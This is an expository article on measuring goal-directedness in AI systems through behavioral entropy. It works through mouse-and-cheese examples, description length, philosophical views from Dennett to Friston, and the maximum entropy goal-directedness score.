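# Low behavioral entropy as evidence of goal-directedness in AI systems

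## What behavioral entropy measures and why it is linked to goals

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system organizes its behavior around bringing about some outcome. AI safety researchers try to measure it because a capable AI system with an unintended goal could do serious harm, and because knowing a system's goals would help people predict its behavior in new situations. Nobody can observe a goal directly, so many proposed measures start from behavior, and several start from how predictable that behavior is.

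The argument for treating predictable behavior as evidence of a goal is that a system with a goal picks the actions that serve it and passes over the rest, so its behavior shows a pattern. A system without a goal has no such reason to be regular. Biehl and Polani (2015) stated this idea most directly in *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*. They imagined an observer watching a sequence of sensor readings, and they defined the sequence's apparent goal-directedness as its compressibility, measured as the length of the raw data minus its length after compression by a standard program. They reasoned that any directedness shows up as a pattern, and that any pattern makes the data easier to compress.

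A thrown ball has no goal, but it scores high on this measure because the equations of motion compress its flight path. To exclude cases like this, Biehl and Polani require a second property, apparent action, meaning that the observer sees the same situation lead to different results and cannot tell from memory which will come next. An observer who remembers where the ball was a moment ago can predict its path, so the ball shows no apparent action. A speck of dust jostled at random by molecules shows plenty of apparent action, but its path barely compresses. A thief guessing the combination of a safe has both properties, because each attempt begins from the same position and the thief never tries a combination twice.

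Some definitions of agency rest on the reverse intuition. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) lists one under which an entity is not an agent if a short formula can describe its behavior. Part of this disagreement comes from conflating different quantities. An observer might try to predict what a system does in a situation the observer can see, what it does when the situation is hidden, or the final outcome. A system can be perfectly predictable in one of these respects and random in another.

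### Policies, utility functions and entropy

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that a system uses to choose an action in each situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. They studied a language model that moves around a grid towards a target square, so a situation is a position on the grid and an action is a move up, down, left or right.

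A utility function represents a candidate goal by assigning a value to each outcome. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid with cheese to its left or right. The utility function "+1 for getting the cheese, −1 for missing it" represents the goal of getting the cheese. Doubling both numbers, or adding ten to each, does not change the goal.

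Entropy measures uncertainty. Claude Shannon set out the measure in 1948, in *Mathematical Theory of Communication*. If the possible events have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero only when one event is certain. For n possible events it reaches its maximum, log n, when all of them are equally likely, and any shift towards equal probabilities raises it. Latham and Roudi (2009), in *Mutual information*, explain that entropy calculated with base-2 logarithms is roughly the number of yes/no questions a good guesser needs, on average, to find out what happened. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, or about 0.693 nats. A choice that goes one way 80% of the time still has an entropy of 0.50 nats.

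"Behavioral entropy" is a loose name for several measures of how unpredictable a system's behavior is. The overall action entropy, H(A), measures how unpredictable the action A is to someone who does not know the situation S. The within-situation entropy, H(A|S), measures how unpredictable the action is to someone who does know the situation. It is the average of the action's entropy in each situation, weighted by how often each situation occurs. Shannon showed that H(A|S) can never exceed H(A), and that the two are equal only when the action is independent of the situation.

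The size of the reduction is the mutual information between situation and action, I(S;A), or situation dependence for short. Rearranged, the definition gives an identity:

H(A) = I(S;A) + H(A|S)

The total variety in a system's actions, H(A), is the sum of the variety that tracks the situation, I(S;A), and the variety that the situation does not account for, H(A|S). This identity holds for any pair of random variables. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the written reasoning of language models, with the model's input in place of S.

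These numbers depend on what the observer counts as the situation. The model that Arghal and colleagues studied writes out some reasoning before it moves. By the end of the reasoning, it assigns a probability close to 1 to a single move, so an observer who counts the reasoning as part of the situation would find almost no entropy. The researchers instead measured entropy by running the model repeatedly on each grid and counting how often it made each move, which also captures the variation that arises while the model reasons.

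### Five mice

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse sees where it is before moving left or right. The table below compares five such mice. The first always goes to the cheese. The second goes to the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on. The third always goes left, the fourth picks a side at random, and the fifth always runs away from the cheese. Outcome entropy is the unpredictability of the result, which here is whether the mouse gets the cheese. All values are in nats.

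| Mouse | Within-situation entropy | Overall action entropy | Situation dependence | Outcome entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always flees the cheese | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The always-left mouse ignores the cheese, yet it has the lowest action entropy of the five, because its next move is certain even to someone who cannot see the cheese. If we took low overall action entropy as the mark of a goal, we would rank this mouse first and the other four equal, including the perfect seeker and the mouse that moves at random.

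Within-situation entropy does better. It separates the seeker from the random mouse and puts the 80% mouse in between. It still gives the always-left mouse a perfect score, and here situation dependence helps, since it is zero for a mouse whose moves have nothing to do with where the cheese is. But the seeker and the fleer have identical values in every column. They do opposite things with equal reliability, and entropy depends only on the probabilities of events, not on which events they belong to. Nothing built from these four numbers alone can tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that avoids it. (MacDermott and colleagues' own score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, also gives both mice the same value, by design.)

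Outcome entropy can also mislead, because it is evidence about a goal only after someone has specified which features of the outcome the goal concerns. In the last column, the outcome is whether the mouse gets the cheese. If the outcome is instead where the mouse ends up, the always-left mouse has an outcome entropy of zero and the seeker has 0.69. A mouse that wanted to be on the left and didn't care about cheese would behave exactly like the always-left mouse.

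Measuring situation dependence requires observing behavior in enough different situations. If the cheese were on the left in every trial, the cheese-seeking mouse and the always-left mouse would produce the same record. The measured I(S;A) would be zero for both, because a situation that never varies cannot explain variation in the action.

### Description length

Some measures of goal-directedness use compression instead of entropy, but the two are closely related. The description length of a behavior is the number of bits or nats needed to specify it under a given model. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates the idea with three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print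 it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and it can be partly compressed.

Probabilities and code lengths convert into each other. If a model gives the data probability P, the best code for the data has a length of about −log P, so more probable data have shorter codes. The model must be encoded too, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) states the resulting principle that the preferred model is the one that minimizes the length of its own encoding plus the length of the data encoded with its help.

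Suppose someone decoding a record of 100 moves by the 80% mouse already knows where the cheese was each time. Encoding the moves as coin tosses takes 69 nats. Encoding them with the hypothesis "goes to the cheese with probability 0.8" takes about 50 nats on average, plus the nats needed to state the hypothesis. The hypothesis therefore shortens the total description, on average, if it can be stated in fewer than 19 nats, which is the mouse's situation dependence, 0.19, multiplied by 100 moves. For the perfect seeker, the saving before stating the hypothesis is all 69 nats.

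If the decoder does not know where the cheese was, the result reverses. The cheese's position was decided by a coin toss, so the seeker's moves, recorded alone, are just as random, and no program will shorten them much. The always-left mouse's moves shrink to almost nothing. This may be the most practical reason to keep the entropies separate, since how far a program can compress the actions depends on H(A) if it is given only the actions, and on H(A|S) if it is also given the situations.

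The length of the hypothesis's description is a weak point. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can have a long description under one code and a short one under another, so the comparison risks becoming arbitrary without a principled way to choose the code. A measure that compares the description lengths of "wants the cheese" and "turns towards the smell" has the same problem.

### Why a goal should lower entropy at all

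The link between goals and low entropy is strongest for outcomes. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) starts from the idea that optimization pushes the world from many possible starting states into a few end states. For example, builders can start with lumber stacked in any number of ways and still end up with a house, even if somebody moves the pile ten feet to the left. If a code gives houses short descriptions and heaps of lumber long ones, the world's description is shorter once the builders have finished.

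Wentworth turns this into an equivalence. For any utility function u over a finite set of outcomes, one can construct a probability model Q in which outcomes with higher utility are more probable, by making Q(x) proportional to exp(u(x)). Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the average number of nats needed to describe the outcome with a code built for Q. If P is the actual distribution of outcomes, that average splits in two:

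average description length = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

The first term is the outcome entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the actual distribution matches the target model and increases as the two become more different.

If getting the cheese scores +1 and missing it scores −1, Q gives the cheese outcome a probability of 0.88. The sum of entropy and divergence is then 0.13 nats for the seeker and 2.13 for the fleer, all of it divergence because both mice have zero outcome entropy. The random mouse's total is 1.13, made up of 0.69 of entropy and 0.43 of divergence, so it does better by this goal than the fleer despite its higher entropy. Pursuing a goal involves both low outcome entropy and settling on an outcome the goal favors, which entropy doesn't measure.

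The link between outcomes and actions is even weaker. If exactly one action is best in each situation, a system that pursues the goal perfectly always takes it, and H(A|S) is zero. But often several actions are equally good. If the mouse has two equally short corridors to the cheese, it can choose between them by coin toss, with 0.69 nats of within-situation entropy, and still reach the cheese every time. When Arghal and colleagues compute the best possible policy for a grid, they let it choose evenly among all the moves tied for best, so their standard of perfect goal pursuit can have positive entropy. Mistakes can also raise entropy. As Arghal and colleagues point out, a system may fail because it lacks ability rather than the goal, and a mouse that is bad at seeking cheese can move much like one that moves at random.

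### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

Low entropy is evidence that a system has a goal only to the extent that it is more likely if the system has that goal than if a rival explanation is true. The likelihood ratio quantifies this by dividing the probability of the observed behavior given the goal by its probability given the rival explanation. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of the goal by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

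Suppose a mouse reaches the cheese in ten trials out of ten. A competent cheese-seeker would do this with probability 1 and a coin-flipping mouse with probability 1/1,024, so the record favors the goal over chance by 1,024 to 1. Against a mouse with a built-in reflex to turn towards the smell of cheese, the ratio is 1, since the reflex predicts the same ten moves. The first few successes make chance an unlikely explanation, but more trials of the same kind can't distinguish the goal from the reflex. If an observer splits the "no goal" possibility evenly between the coin-flipper and the reflex, the overall ratio is just under 2 after ten trials and still just under 2 after ten thousand.

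The ratio also depends on how much the observer knows about the behavior. With two cheese positions and two moves, four policies have zero within-situation entropy: go to the cheese, avoid it, always go left, and always go right. Suppose the rival hypothesis is a fixed rule, equally likely to be any of the four. An observer who learns only that H(A|S) is zero gets a ratio of 1. An observer who learns that the policy is "go to the cheese" gets a ratio of 4 in favor of the cheese goal, because a fixed rule would produce that policy only a quarter of the time. The evidence for the goal therefore comes from which low-entropy policy the mouse follows. The ratio returns to 1 if the goal hypothesis is broadened so that the mouse is equally likely to want the cheese, to want to avoid it, to want to be on the left, or to want to be on the right.

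Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, base their definition of goal-directedness on such a ratio. In one version, the numerator is the probability of getting a policy by drawing a reward function at random and then taking a near-optimal policy for it, and the denominator is the probability of getting the same policy by drawing one at random. They trained a classifier to tell these two sources apart in small artificial environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful feature was whether the policy chose actions that left it stuck in the same state, which reward-seeking policies tended to avoid. They also used the number of steps a policy takes to fall into a loop, which makes sense only for policies that always take the same action in the same state. Within-situation entropy was therefore zero for both kinds of policy, so the classifier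 could not have learned that goals make behavior predictable.

When low entropy is used as evidence of a goal, the choice of alternative explanation matters more than the precision of the entropy estimate. MacDermott and colleagues interpret their score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one, and randomness is the easiest alternative to rule out. Other explanations predict low entropy just as well as a goal does. The system may act from habit, so that a cue triggers an action regardless of the outcome's current value. It may reuse a template, giving the same form of response to different inputs with little regard to their content. It may follow a fixed rule that maps inputs to outputs without representing any result. It may also simply lack options. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a stone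 that cannot move in any direction, for which random and optimal behavior are the same.

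## Philosophical arguments for and against inferring goals from predictable behavior

A falling stone is predictable but has no goal, so anyone who infers goals from predictability has to explain what the stone lacks. The philosopher Daniel Dennett answers that attributing a goal to the stone adds nothing, because we can already predict its fall from physics. Philosophers in an older tradition, including William James, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, answer that the stone has only one way of reaching the ground and will stop at the first ledge in its path.

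### Dennett's argument from economical prediction

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the system's materials and the laws of physics. The design stance leaves out the materials and assumes that the system will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide range of a system's behavior, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and that having them consists only in being predictable in this way.

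The obvious objection to this strategy is that it works on everything. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which someone could describe as a rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett replies that everyone already knew that, and that the describer simply picked beliefs and desires to fit. The same reply applies to a falling stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground by the shortest route predicts its direction, but physics also predicts its speed and time of impact, using only the height and a single constant.

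Predicting a chess-playing computer's next move from the state of its circuits is infeasible in practice, but an opponent who assumes that it wants to win can immediately make useful predictions, though they are far from exact. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimates that an observer using the intentional stance can usually rule out only about 90% of the legal moves. If there are 40 legal moves and the remaining four are equally likely, the observer's uncertainty falls from 3.7 nats to 1.4. The stone is more predictable than the computer because its within-situation entropy is zero, yet an observer has a reason to talk about goals only for the computer. On Dennett's account, the evidence for a goal is how much uncertainty the goal hypothesis removes with less effort than other descriptions would take, and a fair amount of uncertainty may remain.

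This makes goals look relative to the predictor. Robert Nozick raised the objection with imaginary Martians who can track every particle and so predict human behavior without ever mentioning beliefs or desires. Are human goals then only in the eye of the beholder, to use the phrase that Rajcic and Søgaard chose for the title of their critique? Dennett says no. The Martians could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker dialing to order 500 shares of General Motors and still fail to see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. That fact is objective, and the Martians have missed it. (It is also a fact about one end and many means, which puts Dennett closer to the rival tradition than his talk of prediction suggests.)

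### When a pattern is real

*Real Patterns* makes the idea of economy precise with a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five black squares, partly obscured by noise. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A message that describes the squares and then lists the exceptions can be shorter. If noise has flipped 1% of the dots, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 73 bits. At 25% it takes about 730 bits, and at 50% it saves nothing. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone can find it.

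Five black squares form a real pattern but have no goal, so compressibility alone can't be the test for goal-directedness. The compressed description also has to use beliefs and desires. Orseau and colleagues later built a formal test on a similar comparison, between agents that optimize a utility function and devices that follow an input-output rule.

Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their eight neighbors are on. The rule is deterministic, so for an observer who knows the current state of the grid, the entropy of the next state is zero. A square of four "on" cells never changes, while a five-cell shape called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. In principle, someone could build a general-purpose computer from gliders and other shapes on a grid of trillions of cells, and program it to play chess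 against itself. An observer who realized it was playing chess could guess the next move by looking for a good one, while anyone else would have to compute those trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand steps.

Someone who does the full calculation can predict a motionless square and a chess player equally well, but assuming a goal would save far more calculation in predicting the chess player.

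Dennett doesn't think a real pattern in behavior proves there is a matching structure inside. Two programs could produce much the same picture of black squares. One prints sharp squares and adds noise, while the other starts with blurry clumps of dots and sharpens their edges by repeatedly setting each dot to the majority color among its neighbors. In the same way, a person's behavior might fit a set of beliefs and desires without the brain containing a separate item for each.

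More than one goal can fit the same behavior well. Dennett imagines two observers who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to the same woman. Both predict her well and treat their wrong predictions as noise, but they disagree about particular cases, such as whether she will order the steak or the lobster. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them is right. A compression-based measure could therefore be correct to score two candidate goals equally, and more data would not necessarily break the tie.

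### The thermostat

Dennett accepts the thermostat as a minimal case of a system with beliefs and desires. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its internal states are barely about heat. If engineers gradually gave it eyes to spot shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel, it would be suited to fewer other jobs. The claim that it had beliefs about the room's temperature would then become more specific. Dennett sees no point in this process at which real beliefs and goals suddenly begin.

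Jonathan Bennett (1993) argues for a stricter rule in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Under his unity condition, an observer may attribute goals only if they unify episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. His example is a sea animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. If this one pattern covers all its feeding, the behavior is a response to a stimulus, and the observer doesn't need to mention food. Now suppose that different sights and smells set off different movements. The situations have in common only that the animal could do something to get food, and the movements share only a tendency to get it. The observer then needs the idea of getting food to say what the episodes have in common. The thermostat fails this test because "close the switch below 65 degrees" covers everything it does.

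The condition also helps to decide between goals. A monkey that gives an alarm call may want its companions to climb trees, or it may want them to believe that there is a leopard nearby. Bennett suggests looking for calls in situations where the companions would use the information for something other than climbing trees. If the monkey calls then too, wanting them to climb trees does not explain all of its calls.

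The trigger-driven animal and the flexible food-seeker may both respond with perfect regularity, so entropy within a situation may not distinguish them. The length of the shortest rule that describes their behavior does. A single sensory rule describes the trigger-driven animal. Describing the food-seeker this way takes a list of rules that keeps growing as more situations are included, while "does what is likely to get food" stays short. This comparison assumes a language with a short expression for getting food, so it is subject to Grünwald's warning that the length of a hypothesis depends on the code used to express it.

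### Constant ends and varied means

William James argued in 1890 that the mark of a mind is keeping the same end while changing the means. He compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. With nothing in the way, both move in a straight line. If someone covers the magnet with a card, the filings press against it forever, but Romeo, faced with a wall, soon climbs it or finds another way around. Similarly, air bubbles stay trapped under an upturned jar of water, but a frog swims back down and escapes under the rim.

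Suppose a wall blocks the way in half the trials. The filings always go straight, so like the mouse that always goes left, they have an overall action entropy of 0 and an outcome entropy of 0.69 nats. Romeo climbs the wall when he can't go straight, so like the cheese-seeking mouse, he has an overall action entropy of 0.69 nats and an outcome entropy of 0.

In James's tradition, a goal-directed system should therefore show low outcome entropy, high overall action entropy, and high situation dependence. Its action entropy within any one situation can be high or low. Like the mouse with two equally short corridors, Romeo could toss a coin to decide whether to climb over the wall or walk around it, and he would still reach Juliet every time. Without a wall, Romeo and the filings produce identical records, so the test needs obstacles or changes in the starting conditions.

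Braithwaite used the term plasticity for a system's ability to reach the same goal in different circumstances by different forms of activity. Nagel added persistence, the tendency to compensate for disturbances along the way. A ball in a bowl is a problem for both criteria because it meets them without appearing to have a goal. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the rim, taking a different path from each, and returns if someone pushes it.

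Nagel's solution was to require that the variables keeping the goal steady be independent of one another, so that the system has to coordinate them. For example, body temperature depends on the width of blood vessels in the skin and on the rate of metabolism, which could in principle vary separately. The position of the ball in the bowl fixes the force that pulls it back, so there is nothing to coordinate. This requirement excludes the ball but seems to count the thermostat as goal-directed, since a room's temperature does not determine what the boiler does until someone links the two. Nagel and Bennett thus appear to disagree about the thermostat, even though both look for varied means to a goal.

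Nagel also argued against reading too much into the language of goals. As *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* recounts, one can state classical mechanics in teleological language by using extremal principles, which typically describe a motion as the one that makes some quantity as small as possible. One can then describe a falling stone as if it had a goal, exactly as accurately as in the ordinary description. By Dennett's standard, this does not show that the stone has a goal, because the new description predicts no more than the old one and is no easier to use.

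### Who draws the boundary of the system

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) describes goal-directed behavior as a fall in a system's entropy, in which many possible starting states lead to a few end states. For example, a football could start anywhere in the stadium, but it ends up in the net. Samengo also argues the converse, that wherever a system's entropy falls, an observer can name the end states as its goal. A single success isn't enough to show that behavior is goal-directed. A car that travels once from one place to another may or may not be driving itself, and only trips from arbitrary starting points in varying traffic would show whether it is.

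The laws of physics are reversible, so information about the starting state can't vanish. Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that works a sliding door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass from right to left but never back, until all the gas is on the left. A molecule that could have been in either half is now certainly in the left one, so the uncertainty about which half it occupies has dropped by 0.69 nats. An observer who looks only at the gas could say, with good predictive success, that it has the goal of shrinking. But the demon's memory now records where the molecules started. If the observer counts the demon as part of the system, the total entropy hasn't changed and the goal disappears.

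Whether there is a goal therefore depends on where the observer draws the boundary, and Samengo concludes that purposeful agents are constructs of their observers. In one of her examples, plants grow because people count what comes up each spring as the plant and leave out what lies on the ground in autumn. Similarly, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts point out in *The structure of intentional action* that whether something counts as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' causal definition depends on which variables the observer includes.

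The converse claim, that a fall in entropy indicates a goal, counts too many things as goal-directed. Stones dropped from a hundred different heights all finish at ground level, so the entropy of their height falls to zero and they qualify as pursuing a goal. Samengo accepts that any local fall in entropy seems to be enough, but she adds that observers in practice attribute purpose only when the source of the order is hidden or too complex to represent. This condition excludes stones and is essentially Dennett's argument from economy. An attributed goal can also stop being useful for prediction, since "the gas wants to shrink" would be a poor predictor whenever the demon stopped compressing the gas.

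The observer chooses where to draw a system's boundary, but this doesn't make goals arbitrary. Once the boundary is fixed, whether entropy decreases within it is a matter of fact. Dennett says the same about the intentional stance: anyone is free to adopt it, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

### A criterion that asks for high entropy

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts propose a criterion that reverses the usual direction. They want to recognize intentional action from observable data alone, and they draw on neuroscience for five features that make an action more intentional:

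- **Conflict:** the entropy of the next action, given current events, is relatively high.
- **Control:** the action occurs despite events that made it less likely.
- **Memory:** past actions carry information about the next one.
- **Endogeny:** no single event says much about the next action once the previous action is known.
- **Complexity:** events taken together predict the action in a way that no event does alone.

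No single feature is sufficient for inferring that an agent has goals. An agent that chooses among many actions by throwing a die has plenty of conflict but ordinarily no intention behind the choice.

To measure control, they look for events e that lower the probability of an action α that happens anyway, which makes log₂[p(α|e)/p(α)] negative. Their example of a distraction is a $20 bill on the ground on the way to work. Suppose a commuter walks past a certain spot without stopping 99% of the time, but only 25% of the time when a bill is there. Walking past the bill then scores about −2 bits, which they would interpret as resistance to distraction. Oddly, a more committed commuter who would never stop for money scores zero, because the bill doesn't change the probability of walking past.

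A mouse looking for cheese can illustrate endogeny and complexity. Suppose a light and a tone are each on half the time, independently, and the cheese is on the left when exactly one of them is on and on the right otherwise. If a mouse uses the signals to choose the correct side every time, neither signal alone predicts its moves, but the two together predict them completely. All 0.69 nats of its situation dependence therefore come from the combination. A mouse that sees the cheese fails on endogeny, because a single event determines its move.

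Both mice fail the conflict test because their moves can be predicted with certainty from current events. If the signals instead came several steps before the choice and the mouse had to remember them, an observer who saw only an empty corridor at the moment of choice would measure 0.69 nats of conflict. The complexity measure would still pick up the signals because it covers the whole history of events. A high conflict score may therefore mean only that the action can't be predicted from what is in view at that moment.

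Pandžić and colleagues also say what they expect to find in simple tasks. In the table, a "model-free" agent learns which actions have been rewarded, and a "model-based" agent plans using a model of what its actions lead to.

| Feature | Random agent | Reflex agent | Model-free agent | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Control | None | None | Some | Strong |
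| Memory | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Endogeny | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Complexity | Low | Low | Medium | High |

Pandžić and colleagues expect the random agent to have the highest entropy, the reflex agent the lowest, and the planner to fall in between. If they are right, neither high nor low entropy identifies intentional action, and the criterion has to rely on its other four measures. They have not yet tested the criterion on any agent. They also cite earlier work by Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka that found a negative correlation between entropy and intention, which fits the more common view that low entropy indicates intention.

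### The Sphex wasp

Female digger wasps of the genus *Sphex* paralyze crickets and store them in burrows as food for their young. The wasp leaves the cricket at the entrance, inspects the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. When the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. Fabre reported repeating this forty times with the same result. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of behavior that looks intelligent until someone interferes with it.

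If the story is right, the wasp's within-situation entropy over those forty trials is zero, and this regularity is evidence against its having the goal of storing the cricket. A wasp with that goal and some flexibility would eventually skip the inspection. A fixed rule, "cricket at the entrance, so inspect", predicts all forty repetitions. The intentional stance predicts the wasp's behavior well when it is undisturbed but badly when it is disturbed, so a single interference is stronger evidence than any number of normal deliveries. The conclusion still depends on which goal the observer has in mind, because a wasp that aimed never to bring food into an unchecked burrow might reasonably inspect it again after every interruption.

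The story may be wrong, at least as a general description. The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced it in 2013 through the experiments that followed Fabre's and found that the results had always been mixed and that endless repetition was far from standard. Fabre himself saw some wasps take the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions.

Suppose a wasp inspects three times and then drags the cricket in on the fourth. An observer who treats all four trials as the same situation will measure 0.56 nats of within-situation entropy, but one who counts previous interruptions as part of the situation may find a perfectly regular rule. Either way, this wasp does better on James's test than the wasp in the anecdote, because it changes its means when the usual ones fail.

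### The dark room

According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things act to keep their sensations unsurprising over the long run. The surprise of a sensation x is defined as −log Q(x), where Q(x) is the probability of x under the creature's own model of the world. In the theory, creatures can't calculate surprise directly, so they minimize free energy, which is an upper bound on it.

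Critics of the free energy principle, according to which organisms act to minimize surprise, asked why animals don't find a dark, silent room and stay there. Nothing in the room changes, so the animal's sensations would have zero entropy, and so would its actions if it never moved. An observer who treated low entropy as the sign of a goal would have to judge this animal highly goal-directed.

Friston, Chris Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that the dark-room objection confuses the entropy of sensations with surprise relative to a model. A creature that has evolved to expect a rich environment will find a dark room very surprising and leave as soon as it can. They compare this to arriving at a football match and finding the ground empty, which is surprising even though nothing is happening.

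The reply fits the formula that Wentworth used for utility. If P is the actual distribution of sensations and Q is the distribution that the creature's model predicts, average surprise is H(P) + D(P‖Q). Suppose the model gives a probability of 24% to each of four lit scenes and 4% to darkness. In the dark room, H(P) is zero but average surprise is 3.22 nats. If the creature instead moves around and encounters darkness and each lit scene as often as its model predicts, entropy and average surprise are both 1.50 nats. Moving around produces more entropy but less surprise than staying in the dark room, so the reply answers the dark-room objection.

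This doesn't fully answer the general worry. If the creature stayed in one of the lit scenes forever, its average surprise would be 1.43 nats, slightly less than the wanderer's. To explain why the wanderer keeps moving, the model has to include an expectation of change as well as a list of likely scenes. Friston and colleagues can add that expectation, but each such addition uses expectations to explain more of what people ordinarily explain by desires. With a suitable model, even an animal that starves in the dark is minimizing surprise. An observer has to specify Q before the theory can distinguish an animal pursuing its ends from one failing to, and can't get Q by measuring H(P).

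## Maximum entropy goal-directedness and its relation to low entropy

Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, derives a system's expected behavior from a candidate goal, whereas an observer had to specify what Friston's creature expected before judging whether it was pursuing its ends. MacDermott and colleagues work out how a system would behave if it were optimizing a given utility function, then measure how well this predicts its actual behavior. They offer MEG as a formal version of Dennett's idea that attributing goals is justified when it helps with prediction. The name is a little confusing because the method maximizes the entropy of the prediction, but a system needs low within-situation entropy in its own behavior to score highly.

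### How the score works

MacDermott and colleagues first choose the variables and draw them as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others, with a probability distribution attached to each variable. In the mouse example, the position of the cheese influences the mouse's move, and both influence whether the mouse gets the cheese. The observer chooses the move as the decision and getting the cheese as the target, then assigns a utility to each value of the target, such as +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

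The second step is to turn this goal into a prediction. Knowing that the mouse wants the cheese doesn't determine how often it will succeed, since some mice are more competent than others. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every attainable level of expected utility and, for each one, find the most random policy that attains it.

Suppose the expected utility is 0.6, which means getting the cheese 80% of the time. One policy that achieves this goes to the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on. Another goes to the cheese every time when it's on the left and 60% of the time when it's on the right. The second policy has a lower within-situation entropy (0.34 nats instead of 0.50) because it includes a bias to the left that the cheese's location does not explain. MEG uses the first policy as its prediction. This follows the maximum entropy principle of the physicist Edwin Jaynes,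 which Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied to sequences of decisions in 2010. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the principle as selecting the policy least committed to structure beyond what the data require.

The third step is to find which of these maximum entropy policies best predicts the observed behavior, by averaging the log probability it gives to the actions the system takes. The last step is to subtract the score of an observer who guesses uniformly among the available actions. If π is the observed policy, q is a predicted policy and |dom(D)| is the number of options for decision D, the formula is

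MEG(π) = max over q of E_π [ Σ_D ( log q(D | situation) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

The sum covers all the decisions the system makes, and the maximum covers all the maximum entropy policies for the chosen utility function.

For a single decision, these policies all have the same form, known as a Boltzmann policy:

q(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0, the policy is uniformly random. As β increases, the policy favors better actions more strongly, and as β approaches infinity, it takes only the best ones. When β is negative, the policy favors worse actions.

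For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β is log 2, or about 0.69, at which the predicted policy also goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is −0.50 nats. A uniform guess has an average of −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. For the mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best β is infinite, the average log probability is 0, and MEG is 0.69 nats.

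These numbers are average log likelihood ratios. On each trial, the perfect mouse's behavior is twice as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under random movement, so it scores log 2, or 0.69. The mouse with the smell reflex also scores 0.69, because MEG only compares the cheese hypothesis with random movement.

Letting β vary also keeps the score from depending on the units of utility. If we fixed β at 1, the cheese hypothesis would predict the 80% mouse fairly well, with an average log probability of −0.53. Doubling the utilities to +2 and −2 would leave the goal unchanged but make the hypothesis's predictions so extreme that the average fell to −0.82, worse than guessing. Under MEG, the best β halves and the score stays at 0.19.

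Multiplying the utilities by −1 doesn't change the score either, so a mouse that always flees the cheese also gets 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be accidental, and that a mouse that consistently misses the cheese isn't doing so by accident. Anyone who prefers a signed measure can make the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random.

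### Computing MEG over many steps

Most systems make a series of decisions, and early ones affect which situations come later. MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm for Markov decision processes, in which the next situation depends only on the current situation and action. It starts at the last step and works backwards, giving each action a "soft" value:

Q_t(s, d) = E[ U_t + (1/β) log Σ_d′ exp(β Q_{t+1}(s′, d′)) ]

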